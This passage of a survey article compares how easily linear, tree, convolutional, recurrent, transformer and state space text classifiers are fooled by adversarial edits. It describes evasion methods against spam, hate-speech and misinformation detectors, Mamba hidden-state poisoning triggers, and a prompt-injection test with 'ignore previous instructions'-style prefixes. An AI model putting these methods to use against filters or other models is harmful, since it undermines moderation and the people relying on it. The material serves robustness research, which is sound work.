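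Maximum entropy was also the better filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. The good words therefore come from the data, but the training method affects how much each one helps an attacker.

### Filters that compress

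One proposed defence was to stop treating words as separate features. A compression-based filter learns one model of spam and one of legitimate mail, and assigns each message to the class whose model compresses it better. Burago and Lowd (2015), in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, attacked a filter of this kind that estimates how likely each character is, given the three before it. It blocks a message when

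(1 / |x|) · log [f_spam(x) / f_legit(x)] ≥ α,

where |x| is the length of the message, f_spam(x) and f_legit(x) are its probabilities under the two models, and α is the threshold. The filter mislabelled only about 2% of test messages from a public collection.

Burago and Lowd assumed that the attacker has a sample of mail similar to the filter's training data. The attacker uses this sample to learn which character sequences are most useful for getting past the filter, then generates random text full of them and appends it until the message gets through. The attack worked on every blocked spam message, increasing message length by a median of 8% and a mean of 11%. (The paper's introduction gives 11% as the median, but its results table gives 8%.) Appending text that imitated legitimate mail was much less efficient, with a median increase of 70%. Giving the filter more context didn't help.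 Even when it used the ten preceding characters, the median increase was 7%.

This filter works very differently from naive Bayes but has much the same weakness. The probability of a message is a product with one factor per character, so its logarithm is a sum. Roughly, every run of four characters has its own weight, and the attacker adds runs with very negative weights. The runs overlap, so the attacker can't choose them freely, but this evidently didn't hinder the attack much.

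### Is padding the same thing as a small edit?

These attacks arguably have little in common with changing "moving" to "stirring" in a film review. A spam email with a hundred innocent words added at the end is still spam, so it counts as an adversarial text, but TextFooler has much stricter rules about how a text can be changed. Perhaps linear classifiers are vulnerable to padding but not to small edits.

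Dalvi and colleagues had already tried an attack closer to modern ones. They gave the attacker full knowledge of a naive Bayes filter trained on mail from a linguistics mailing list, assigned a penalty to each edit, and computed the successful attack with the lowest total penalty for each message. The sorting procedure above finds this attack when all edits have the same penalty. If penalties differ, for example because adding longer words is penalized more, finding it becomes a knapsack problem, which they solved by dynamic programming.

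The test data contained 481 spam messages, of which the filter missed 94 before any attack. When the attacker could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. When the attacker could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, it missed 408. Assuming those 408 include the original 94, the synonym attack succeeded on 314 of the 387 messages the filter had caught, or 81%. Some of the replacements probably read badly, because WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word and the attack didn't have to pick the right sense.

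A stricter comparison tests linear and neural classifiers with the same small edits to the same texts. Li and colleagues did this with TextBugger, the misspelling attack described earlier. They trained a logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM on MR (short extracts from film reviews), IMDB (full-length film reviews) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. The attack had white-box access to all three models. It could misspell words, split them with a space or replace them with near neighbours, as long as the result stayed similar enough to the original.

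| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Logistic regression | 73.7% | 92.7% |
| MR | Convolutional network | 78.1% | 85.1% |
| MR | LSTM | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| Toxic comments | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| Toxic comments | Convolutional network | 93.5% | 82.5% |
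| Toxic comments | LSTM | 90.7% | 94.8% |

The logistic regression was the easiest model to fool on both sets of film reviews. On IMDB, the attack changed only 4.9% of the words, or about ten per review. Changing 10% of the words at random fooled the model less than 3% of the time, so, like BERT, it is vulnerable specifically to worst-case edits.

The effect of being neural, as defined earlier and averaged over the two networks, is −10 percentage points on MR, −7 on IMDB and −4 on toxic comments. If neural architecture were the main cause of the vulnerability, these effects should be large and positive.

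But these results don't show that networks are safer. On toxic comments, the LSTM was easier to fool than the logistic regression. A second table in the same paper, on transfer between models, lists 88.2% for the LSTM on MR instead of 80.2%, which would cut its advantage over the logistic regression from 12.5 points to 4.5.

The difference in clean accuracy is another reason for caution. The logistic regression was 6.4 points less accurate than the LSTM on MR and 8.6 points less accurate on IMDB. A less accurate model may have smaller margins even on the texts it classifies correctly, which would make those predictions easier to overturn whether or not the model is linear.

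There is also some doubt about what the linear model took as input. Li and colleagues name only one set of features, ready-made word embeddings called GloVe, and don't explain how they turned a review into input for the logistic regression. They also ran attacks on it that work by shifting embeddings, so it probably used embeddings too, perhaps averaged over the review. In that case its score would be

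b + β · (1/n) Σ_i e_i = b + (1/n) Σ_i (β · e_i),

where n is the number of words and e_i is the embedding of word i. This is still a sum with one term per word. The argument about closing the gap therefore holds whether the model used averaged embeddings or word counts. If it did use embeddings, the comparison with the networks is actually cleaner, since all three models then start from the same representation of each word.

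### When the simple model is just as accurate

A test on complaints to a US financial regulator compared models that did not differ in accuracy. In *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) trained three models to sort 17,000 complaints into four kinds of product. The first was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has the same form as logistic regression but picks its weights to leave a wide margin between the classes. The second was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Both used TF-IDF features, word counts that give less weight to words found in many documents. The third was a convolutional network with GloVe embeddings.

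The attack replaced up to 30% of the words with words that had similar embeddings. It found the important words by using the gradient in the neural network and by scoring each word separately in the other two models. The strongest version also used BERT to choose replacements that fit the context.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
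| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.68 | 23% |
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40% |

The network comes between the two simpler models. Under attack, the linear SVM did worse than always choosing the most common category, which would be right 61% of the time. So low accuracy alone can't explain a linear model's vulnerability.

The ranking of the classifiers does depend on the size of the attack. When Singh and colleagues replaced only 5% of the words, without using BERT, accuracy fell to 0.80 for the SVM, 0.79 for XGBoost and 0.77 for the network, so the network did slightly worse than the other two. Replacing 30% of the words is also not a small edit, and the accuracy figures are correct only if every altered complaint still belongs in its original category.

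### Trees and kernels

The argument about closing the gap doesn't apply directly to decision trees, because a tree can make its check for one word depend on whether another is present. Nor does it apply directly to an SVM with a curved boundary, which scores a text by its similarity to particular training examples, using a similarity function called a kernel. Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, tested both kinds, along with two recurrent networks and CyberBERT, a version of BERT for detecting bullying. Their word-level attack follows TextFooler. These are some of their results on Instagram, where each text is a whole session of comments. F1 combines the share of bullying that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

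| Model | Features | Clean F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM | Word counts | 0.59 | 4% |
| Kernel SVM | TF-IDF of character sequences | 0.58 | 82% |
| Random forest | TF-IDF of words | 0.65 | 3% |
| Naive Bayes | TF-IDF of words | 0.62 | 49% |
| XGBoost | TF-IDF of words | 0.73 | 41% |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | Embeddings | 0.68 | 88% |
| CyberBERT | BERT's word pieces | 0.75 | 12% |

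There are neural and non-neural models among both the most and the least vulnerable classifiers. The kernel SVM has nearly the same clean F1 with two different sets of features, but the attack success rate is 4% with one and 82% with the other. This 78-point difference is about as large as the whole difference between the random forest and the GRU.

The low success rates may overstate how robust these models are. A model that gives every text the same label is impossible to fool, and some of these models tend towards one label. With the features in the table, the random forest catches only 51% of the bullying. One of the attack's rules may also make forests harder to fool. When a substitution doesn't flip the label, the attack keeps it only if it passes a threshold of 0.1. If that means a drop of 0.1 in the model's probability, very few single-word substitutions could achieve it against a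 vote of 1,000 trees, and the attack would discard small changes that might together have flipped the label.

CyberBERT's short input limit may also have made it harder to attack. Juarez and colleagues gave it only 30 tokens, while an Instagram session averages 590 words, so most edits would never reach the model. This can't be the full explanation, because the attack success rate was also low on tweets (15%), which average 13 words.

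Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give good reason to suspect that forests look robust because the attacks used to test them are weak. They turned the search for the smallest successful edit into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly, even though a tree's output has flat stretches and sudden jumps. Random forests and boosted trees were both extremely easy to fool. The test used images of handwritten digits, so the finding might not carry over to text, but it shows that averaging many trees does not by itself protect a classifier.

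Tree-based classifiers can also fail badly on text when enough of the words no longer match the model's vocabulary. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) covers detectors of phishing by text message. Its heaviest attack causes this mismatch by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. On a measure of degradation, a random forest and XGBoost, both using TF-IDF features, scored 0.95 and 0.99, which means near-total failure. A network with convolutional and recurrent layers scored 0.49. Under another attack, which mixed in words from another language, XGBoost (0.25) did about as well as the network (0.27), and the random forest did much worse (0.70).

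Juarez and colleagues also used look-alike letters, but they fooled random forests on Instagram at most 3% of the time. Text length probably explains much of the difference. A 590-word session still contains plenty of evidence after a few words are disguised, but a text message may contain only two or three words that reveal its class.

### A linear classifier that is hard to fool

Some simple classifiers resist even strong attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*, Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022) trained linear SVMs to tell human writing from the output of GPT-2, an early language model. One SVM used 1,024 numbers computed by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Another used ten statistics of the text, including two readability scores, how closely its word frequencies follow the usual pattern in human writing, and how many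 clichés it contains. A third used both sets.

| Features of the linear SVM | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate | DeepWordBug success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.0% | 96.2% | 61.5% |
| Ten statistics | 70.5% | 15.6% | 3.5% |
| Both | 81.0% | 27.8% | 8.0% |

DeepWordBug is the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues. The classifier is linear in all three cases, so the large differences must come from the features. The features probably matter because readability scores and frequency curves summarise the whole text, so replacing one word barely changes them. Each edit closes only a tiny part of the gap to the decision threshold, whereas in a spam filter one well-chosen word can close more than half of it.

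The SVM that used only the ten statistics was less accurate, and a low attack success rate against a weaker model is hard to interpret, as with the random forests. But the SVM with both sets of features was the most accurate of the three, and TextFooler fooled it less than a third as often as it fooled the SVM that used only RoBERTa features.

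## With the data held fixed, how much does the network's architecture matter?

Linear SVMs with different features varied greatly in vulnerability, so a fair comparison of neural architectures should use the same input representation and pretraining, as well as the same labelled texts and attack. The comparisons closest to this are between convolutional and recurrent networks.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

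Jin and colleagues used the same GloVe word embeddings for their convolutional network and LSTM, and ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they report before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 96.4% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 85.0% |
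| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.8% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| Fake news | 83.6% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

The convolutional network was easier to fool than the LSTM on every dataset, but always by less than 3 points. Switching either network from IMDB to fake news made a difference of about 17 points.

Success rates this close to 100% can hide differences in how hard the models are to fool. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words for the convolutional network, 5.1% for the LSTM and 6.1% for BERT, or roughly 8, 11 and 13 words per review. It also needed 524, 666 and 1,134 queries, respectively. By this measure the LSTM is usually a little more robust than the convolutional network, though on fake news the order reverses.

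*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) tested three other synonym attacks on a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM. On IMDB, every attack reduced both networks' accuracy to below 3%. The largest gap between the networks was on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, under PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 6.8% for the convolutional network and from 74.7% to 12.2% for the LSTM, success rates of about 91% and 84%.

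The LSTM isn't always safer than the convolutional network, since TextBugger fooled the LSTM more often on toxic comments. So there is little evidence that either convolution or recurrence is consistently safer.

### Attention and recurrence

BERT was harder to fool than the other two networks on all five datasets, but its pretraining could explain this as easily as its use of attention could.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by training a smaller BERT with three layers and no pretraining. They compared it on Yelp reviews with an ordinary BERT and a bidirectional LSTM that had an attention layer on top. On clean text, the LSTM was 90.7% accurate, the small BERT 87.3% and the ordinary BERT 93.7%. The attacks could change only one word, and used 100 reviews that all three models had labelled correctly.

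| Attack | LSTM | BERT, no pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym from a fixed list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word with least attention, random replacements | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Word with most attention, random replacements | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Most influential word, random replacements | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Most influential word, replacement with similar sentence embedding | 78% | 53% | 50% |

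(Except in the top row, the attacker keeps trying replacements until one works.)

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks, pretrained or not. In the attack on the most influential word, replacing the LSTM with the small BERT lowers the success rate by 26 points, and pretraining lowers it by only 1 more. When the attack uses synonyms, the same two changes lower it by 12 points and then 9. The one exception to their conclusion is the attack on the word with the least attention, which succeeded twice as often against the small BERT as against the LSTM.

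Results on other tasks show the same pattern, though these comparisons don't include an unpretrained BERT. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest attack fooled the LSTM 95% of the time and BERT 75%. In machine translation, an attacker trying to force a chosen word into the output succeeded 27.5% of the time against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer.

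The size of the advantage on Yelp is doubtful, however. The attacks with random replacements can turn "good" into "bad", and the classifier should then change its label. The version that looks for a similar sentence embedding was supposed to prevent this. But when Hsieh and colleagues showed the resulting texts to people, their answers matched the original label only 69% of the time for texts that had fooled BERT and 52% for texts that had fooled the LSTM, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

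A crude correction is to multiply each success rate by the share of human answers that matched. This gives 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, and shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 6. The synonym list is a fairer test because it limits the attacks on both models to the same mild edits. In that test, the LSTM is still easier to fool than the small BERT, but with 100 texts the 12-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

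### Why attention might limit the damage

Hsieh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, about how far a change to one word can spread. In a self-attention layer, the match between positions i and j has the score

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j,

where x_i and x_j are the embeddings at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. The layer converts these scores into the attention weights described earlier. Now suppose an attacker changes the word at position m, so that its embedding moves by Δ. For every other position i only one score changes, s_im, and it changes by

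x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ.

This is the inner product of x_i with a vector that is the same for every i. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so the product should be small for most positions. More precisely, if the embeddings are uniformly distributed over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and Δ has length at most δ, then the average size of the change is at most

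Cδ / √d, where C = ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖.

The probability that a score changes by ε or more is therefore at most Cδ / (ε√d). BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so √d is about 28.

A simple recurrent network instead computes its summaries in order,

z_i = σ(A x_i + B z_{i−1}),

where A and B are learned matrices and σ is a squashing function. Changing the word at position m therefore alters the summary there and at every later position.

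The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are very different from the conditions of a real attack. It fixes Δ and then averages over random embeddings, whereas an attacker sees the text first and looks for the Δ that does the most damage. Real embeddings are also not uniformly distributed. A favourable review contains several words of praise with similar embeddings, so a change that affects the score at one of them may well affect it at the others.

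The theorem also covers only the scores. The output at position i includes the changed word multiplied by its attention weight a_im, so it would shift by a_im · W_V Δ even if no score changed, where W_V is the matrix applied to each word before averaging.

A more basic problem is that almost the same bound applies to the original scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, their average size is at most C / √d. If C is small enough to make the changes negligible, the scores are negligible too, and attention averages the words equally. But when C is large enough for attention to weight some words more than others, swapping one word for another (with δ near 1) may change a score by about as much as the score itself.

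The comparison with recurrence is also uneven, because a change that alters every later summary may alter each one only slightly. Hsieh and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than the theorem. After a successful one-word attack, the embeddings inside the LSTM had moved by an average of 83% of their original length, compared with 56% inside BERT. But this BERT was pretrained, so we can't tell from the measurements whether attention or pretraining made the difference.

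### Small and large models on misinformation

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024) compared a wider range of model sizes in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks: spotting hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They trained a small bidirectional LSTM from scratch and fine-tuned BERT and the 2-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Google's language model Gemma.

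BODEGA gives an attack a score of zero on a text if the classifier's label doesn't change. If the label does change, the score is the similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts multiplied by their similarity in spelling. An average near 1 would mean that the attack nearly always changes the label with tiny edits. The table gives the score of the best of eight attacks when the attacker starts from a non-credible text that the model has correctly identified.

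| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The LSTM was the easiest to attack on every task. It used BERT's tokenizer, so a difference in tokenization can't explain its vulnerability. But it was also the least accurate model and had no pretraining.

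BERT and Gemma are both transformers, but the attack score on fact checking was 27% higher for the larger Gemma than for BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on clean text. On hyperpartisan news, however, the larger Gemma was by far the hardest to attack. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The differences between BERT and Gemma could therefore come from pretraining, fine-tuning or size as easily as from details of their architecture.

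### State space models and a defence

State space models are a newer alternative to transformers. Like a recurrent network, they read tokens in order and keep a running summary, called the hidden state. In the model known as S4, the update is linear:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B v_t, y_t = C h_t + D v_t,

where v_t is the embedding of word t, h_t is the hidden state, y_t is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices.

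Bouri and Saoud trained S4 on IMDB with the same kind of embeddings as their convolutional network and LSTM. It was 88.1% accurate on clean text, close to the other two, and it also did badly under attack. They then trained all three with a defence that limits how strongly the output can respond to the input. For a function F, they define a growth bound matrix M as one in which

|∂F_i / ∂x_j| ≤ M_ij for every possible input x.

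If an edit changes the input by δ, each output can then change by at most

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j|.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual classification error and all the entries of M. For S4, M is easy to compute because the update is linear. The entries of M are the absolute values of the entries of CB + D and CA.

The defence worked much better on the convolutional network and the LSTM than on S4. Under PWWS, it raised accuracy on IMDB from 0.6% to 76.3% for the convolutional network and from 0.2% to 76.8% for the LSTM, and neither lost any clean accuracy. S4 reached only 49.4% with the defence. Under PSO, another synonym attack, the defended convolutional network and LSTM both kept 84.3% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for S4.

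So architecture may matter more for how well a defence works than for how vulnerable a model is without one. Bouri and Saoud don't explain why S4 benefited less. For both S4 and the LSTM, the bound covers a single step, and a change can grow or fade over the many steps that follow in a long review.

The matrix can't be used to rank undefended architectures by robustness. Before the defence, its entries added up to 10,475 for the convolutional network and 96.5 for the LSTM, yet synonym attacks beat both almost every time. The totals aren't on a common scale, because the convolutional network's covers a layer that reads the whole text, while the LSTM's covers a single step.

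### How an attacker can overwrite a hidden state

A transformer can look back at any earlier token, but a state space model has to fit whatever it remembers into a hidden state of fixed size. Mamba, a successor to S4, chooses how much of the old state to keep according to the token it is reading:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t.

Here x_t is the input at step t, and A_t and B_t both depend on it. After L more tokens, the state is

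h_{t+L} = (A_{t+L} · … · A_{t+1}) h_t + (contributions of the L new tokens).

A_t is diagonal, so it simply multiplies each number in the old state by a factor. If none of these factors is larger than ρ, and ρ is below 1, then at most ρ^L of the old state survives. With ρ = 0.3 and six tokens, that is less than a thousandth. The new tokens fill the space, and the model can't reread the earlier text to recover what it has lost. (An LSTM could in principle suffer the same fate, because its forget gate also shrinks the old summary at each step.)

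In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) searched for six-token sequences, or triggers, that have this effect. They built each trigger one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each step. After the best trigger, the state of Mamba's first block was almost the same whether or not a passage came before the trigger (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction).

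To find out whether this affects answers, they compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer. The models have the same number of weights and the same maximum input length. Both were pretrained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and neither was fine-tuned. This is the cleanest available test of a weakness specific to one architecture, because it controls for both pretraining data and size.

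Each prompt began with the abstract of a scientific paper, followed by a trigger, six unrelated abstracts and true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The seven triggers were short, plain-language phrases, either imitations of the end of a task or instructions to ignore what came before. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

| Model | Score without a trigger | Average score with a trigger |
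|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 |

Mamba's score fell by more than 60%. Pythia's score didn't fall, but it had little room to, since it started at only 0.033, which corresponds to about 52% correct answers. The best-matched comparison therefore can't show that a transformer resists the triggers.

Le Mercier and colleagues added a stronger transformer, SmolLM3-3B, which answered everything correctly without a trigger and never scored below 0.983 with one. This avoids the problem of a model whose score is already too low to fall further, but the models are no longer carefully matched, because SmolLM3 had different training data and had also been trained to follow instructions. They knew of no comparable Mamba model with such training, and they base their argument mainly on the mechanism.

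The mechanism has some support. Five of the seven triggers reduced Mamba's accuracy by a statistically significant 5 to 8 percentage points. One trigger about deletion reduced it by 7.5 points, and a harmless version stating that the model would *keep* the text still reduced it by 5.4, so the effect wasn't merely a response to an instruction to forget.

But overwriting the first block's state is not enough to cause failure. Most of the triggers that Le Mercier and colleagues optimised to overwrite it did less damage than the plain phrases. Failure correlated much more strongly with unusually large outputs in the middle of the network, which the equations above don't predict.

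### What happened to Jamba

Jamba-1.7-Mini is a hybrid with 52 billion weights. Seven-eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks, and the rest use attention, which might recover what the Mamba blocks lose. The plain triggers had practically no effect on it, and its score never fell below 0.99.

One optimised trigger, which contained a special end-of-document marker, reduced both Jamba's and Pythia's scores to zero. Pythia lacks the hidden state that a trigger could overwrite in a state space model, so Jamba's collapse is not evidence of a weakness specific to state space models. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the same trigger, which suggests that instruction tuning matters here.

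Le Mercier and colleagues base their claim about Jamba on a different test, of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text a model is processing and succeeds if the model follows it. Adding a trigger-like prefix to the hidden instruction raised the attack's score from 0.490 to 0.743 for Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 for a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 for one with 70 billion.

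The test shows that Jamba is more vulnerable to the whole prefix, but it's weak evidence that an overwritten state is the cause. The part of the prefix that imitates a completed task, which caused most of the damage to Mamba, multiplied the attack's score by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama. Another part, which tells the model to ignore its instructions, weakened the attack on that Llama and so reduced the effect of the whole prefix.

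Overwriting also differs from ordinary misclassification. When an attacker changes "moving" to "stirring" in a film review, the classifier still has the whole review available but gives it the wrong label. In the Mamba test, the relevant passage stays unchanged, but the model loses information from it before the question arrives. A Mamba classifier might well lose information from a review in the same way if an attacker inserted a trigger phrase after it, though the phrase would be conspicuous.

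Overwriting also can't explain why synonym attacks work in general. Convolutional networks have no running state to overwrite, yet TextFooler fooled one on every IMDB review that the network had labelled correctly. Mamba may have a weakness from its architecture in addition to the one it probably shares with other classifiers.

### BERT and ELECTRA

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* reports that architecture has a large effect. The study ran six attacks on ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, using texts from four English review datasets. The second model in each pair is a further fine-tuned version of the first. In all eight pairs that the study classes as BERT, the attacks fooled the second model more often, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (the introduction gives 12.6). In the two ELECTRA pairs, the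 second model was harder to fool.

If fine-tuning had helped two of the ten pairs at random, the chance that both would be the ELECTRA pairs would have been 1 in 45. The pattern may well be real, but architecture is an unlikely explanation because BERT and ELECTRA are both transformers with similar designs. They differ mainly in pretraining. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while ELECTRA learns to detect which words another network has replaced. The study suggests that this pretraining makes ELECTRA better at resisting attacks that replace words, which is plausible but would be an effect of training rather than architecture.

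The pairs also differ in their tasks and languages. One ELECTRA pair detects signs of suicidal intent, and the other works with Malay and English. The BERT group includes models for financial news, Japanese sentiment and harassment in Spanish. Attacking all these models with English reviews is an odd test, because a film review has no obvious correct label in a task like detecting suicidal intent.

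Changing the training data can make BERT more or less vulnerable to attack, even when its architecture stays the same. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), an attack called A2T fooled a BERT classifier 25.4% of the time after fine-tuning on a single dataset. The success rate fell to 19.0% when the model was first trained on a second dataset, and rose to 33.0% when it was first trained on a third dataset instead. Under another attack, TextFooler, the three rates were all between 64% and 67%, so the size of the effect depends on the attack.

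### What else changes with the architecture

Attack success rates can differ between two models because an edit shifts one model's output more or because one model had a smaller margin before the edit. Architecture could affect both the shift and the margin, but so could nearly every other difference between an LSTM and BERT.

Pretraining is the most obvious explanation other than architecture. In Hsieh and colleagues' synonym attack, it seems to account for 9 of the 21 points between the LSTM and the pretrained BERT. But the BERT without pretraining was also smaller, so some of those 9 points may reflect size. Size is also hard to separate from architecture in the BODEGA comparison, where the LSTM had about a million weights and BERT had hundreds of times as many.

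Two models with the same basic architecture can also differ noticeably in robustness. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* compares mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual transformers with different pretraining. XLM-RoBERTa did better on clean messages, but when letters were most heavily disguised, its degradation score was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for mBERT.

Attacking only correctly labelled texts doesn't fully control for clean accuracy, because a more accurate model may also be more confident about those texts.

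The control fails completely when a model hasn't learned the task. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT on the film-review phrases of SST-2. BERT labelled 48 of 100 texts correctly, slightly below chance, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48, a success rate of 93.75%.

That success rate would be ordinary against a BERT classifier that had learned the task, but here the attack mostly reversed answers that were correct by chance. In Wang and Lin's tests on the same dataset, TextFooler had almost the same success rate, 92.8%, against a BERT classifier with 91.5% clean accuracy.

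Gidatkar and colleagues also report attack success rates of 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5, another transformer, and conclude that both are far more robust than BERT. The RoBERTa figure comes from seven attacks, because the model had already misclassified the other 13 of the 20 texts and the attacker skipped them. Seven failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. A model this inaccurate might also resist attack because it gives nearly every text the same label.

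## How much depends on whether a model reads words or characters?

Most comparisons between an LSTM and BERT change both the architecture and the input, which is whole words for the LSTM and pieces of words for BERT. This difference in input probably matters little when an attacker replaces "moving" with "stirring", since nearly every tokenizer has both words in its vocabulary. It matters much more when the attacker misspells a word or deletes a space.

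### One typo, three kinds of input

The table shows what three kinds of model would receive if an attacker changed one letter or deleted one space in the sentence "The acting is superb". A plus sign marks a piece that continues a word. The subword splits are only illustrative, because each vocabulary splits unfamiliar strings differently.

| Units | Original | "The acting is supurb" | "The actingis superb" |
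|---|---|---|---|
| Words | the, acting, is, superb | the, acting, is, *unknown* | the, *unknown*, superb |
| Subwords | the, acting, is, superb | the, acting, is, sup, +urb | the, acting, +is, superb |
| Characters | 20 characters | the same 20 with one letter changed | the same 20 with one space missing |

A word model replaces "supurb" with the same "unknown" token it uses for every other word outside its dictionary, including the earlier example "fo0lish". The model's label then depends partly on which class that token was associated with in training.

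A subword tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. Byte-pair encoding, for example, builds its vocabulary by starting with single symbols and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. A misspelling such as "supurb" is too rare to have its own token, so it is split into pieces the model learned from unrelated words. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. Spacing errors can have a similar effect. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") makes the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produce the fragments "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

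Character models lose the least evidence when a letter changes. For example, a linear classifier can have one weight for every run of one to five characters (a character n-gram). "Superb" contains 20 such runs. Changing the "e" alters 11 of them but leaves 9, including "sup", so the classifier still has some of the evidence.

### Seven hate speech classifiers

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested how much these differences matter in practice. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers. Two of them, a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward neural network), use character n-grams. The other five use words and consist of a logistic regression, an LSTM, and three copies of a network that feeds the output of a convolutional layer into a GRU, each trained on different data.

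The character models were trained on Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not (W in the table below). The word models were trained on tweets. Annotators sorted the tweets in T1 as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and T1* merges the last two classes. T2 contains racist and sexist tweets, and T3 contains hate directed at refugees and Muslims.

The attacker changes only hateful texts and never sees the inside of the model. Gröndahl and colleagues tried six attacks:

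- swapping two inner letters of a word at random
- replacing letters with digits that look like them
- splitting words with a space
- removing all spaces
- appending 10 to 50 common English words
- appending 10 to 50 words that are common in the non-hateful training texts

A final attack removes all spaces and adds the word "love". The scores are F1 for the hate class.

| Model (training data) | No attack | Typos | Digits | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words | Non-hateful words | Spaces removed + "love" |
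|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters (W) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Perceptron, characters (W) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| CNN+GRU, words (T1*) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, words (T2) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words (T3) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
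| LSTM, words (T2) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, words (T1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

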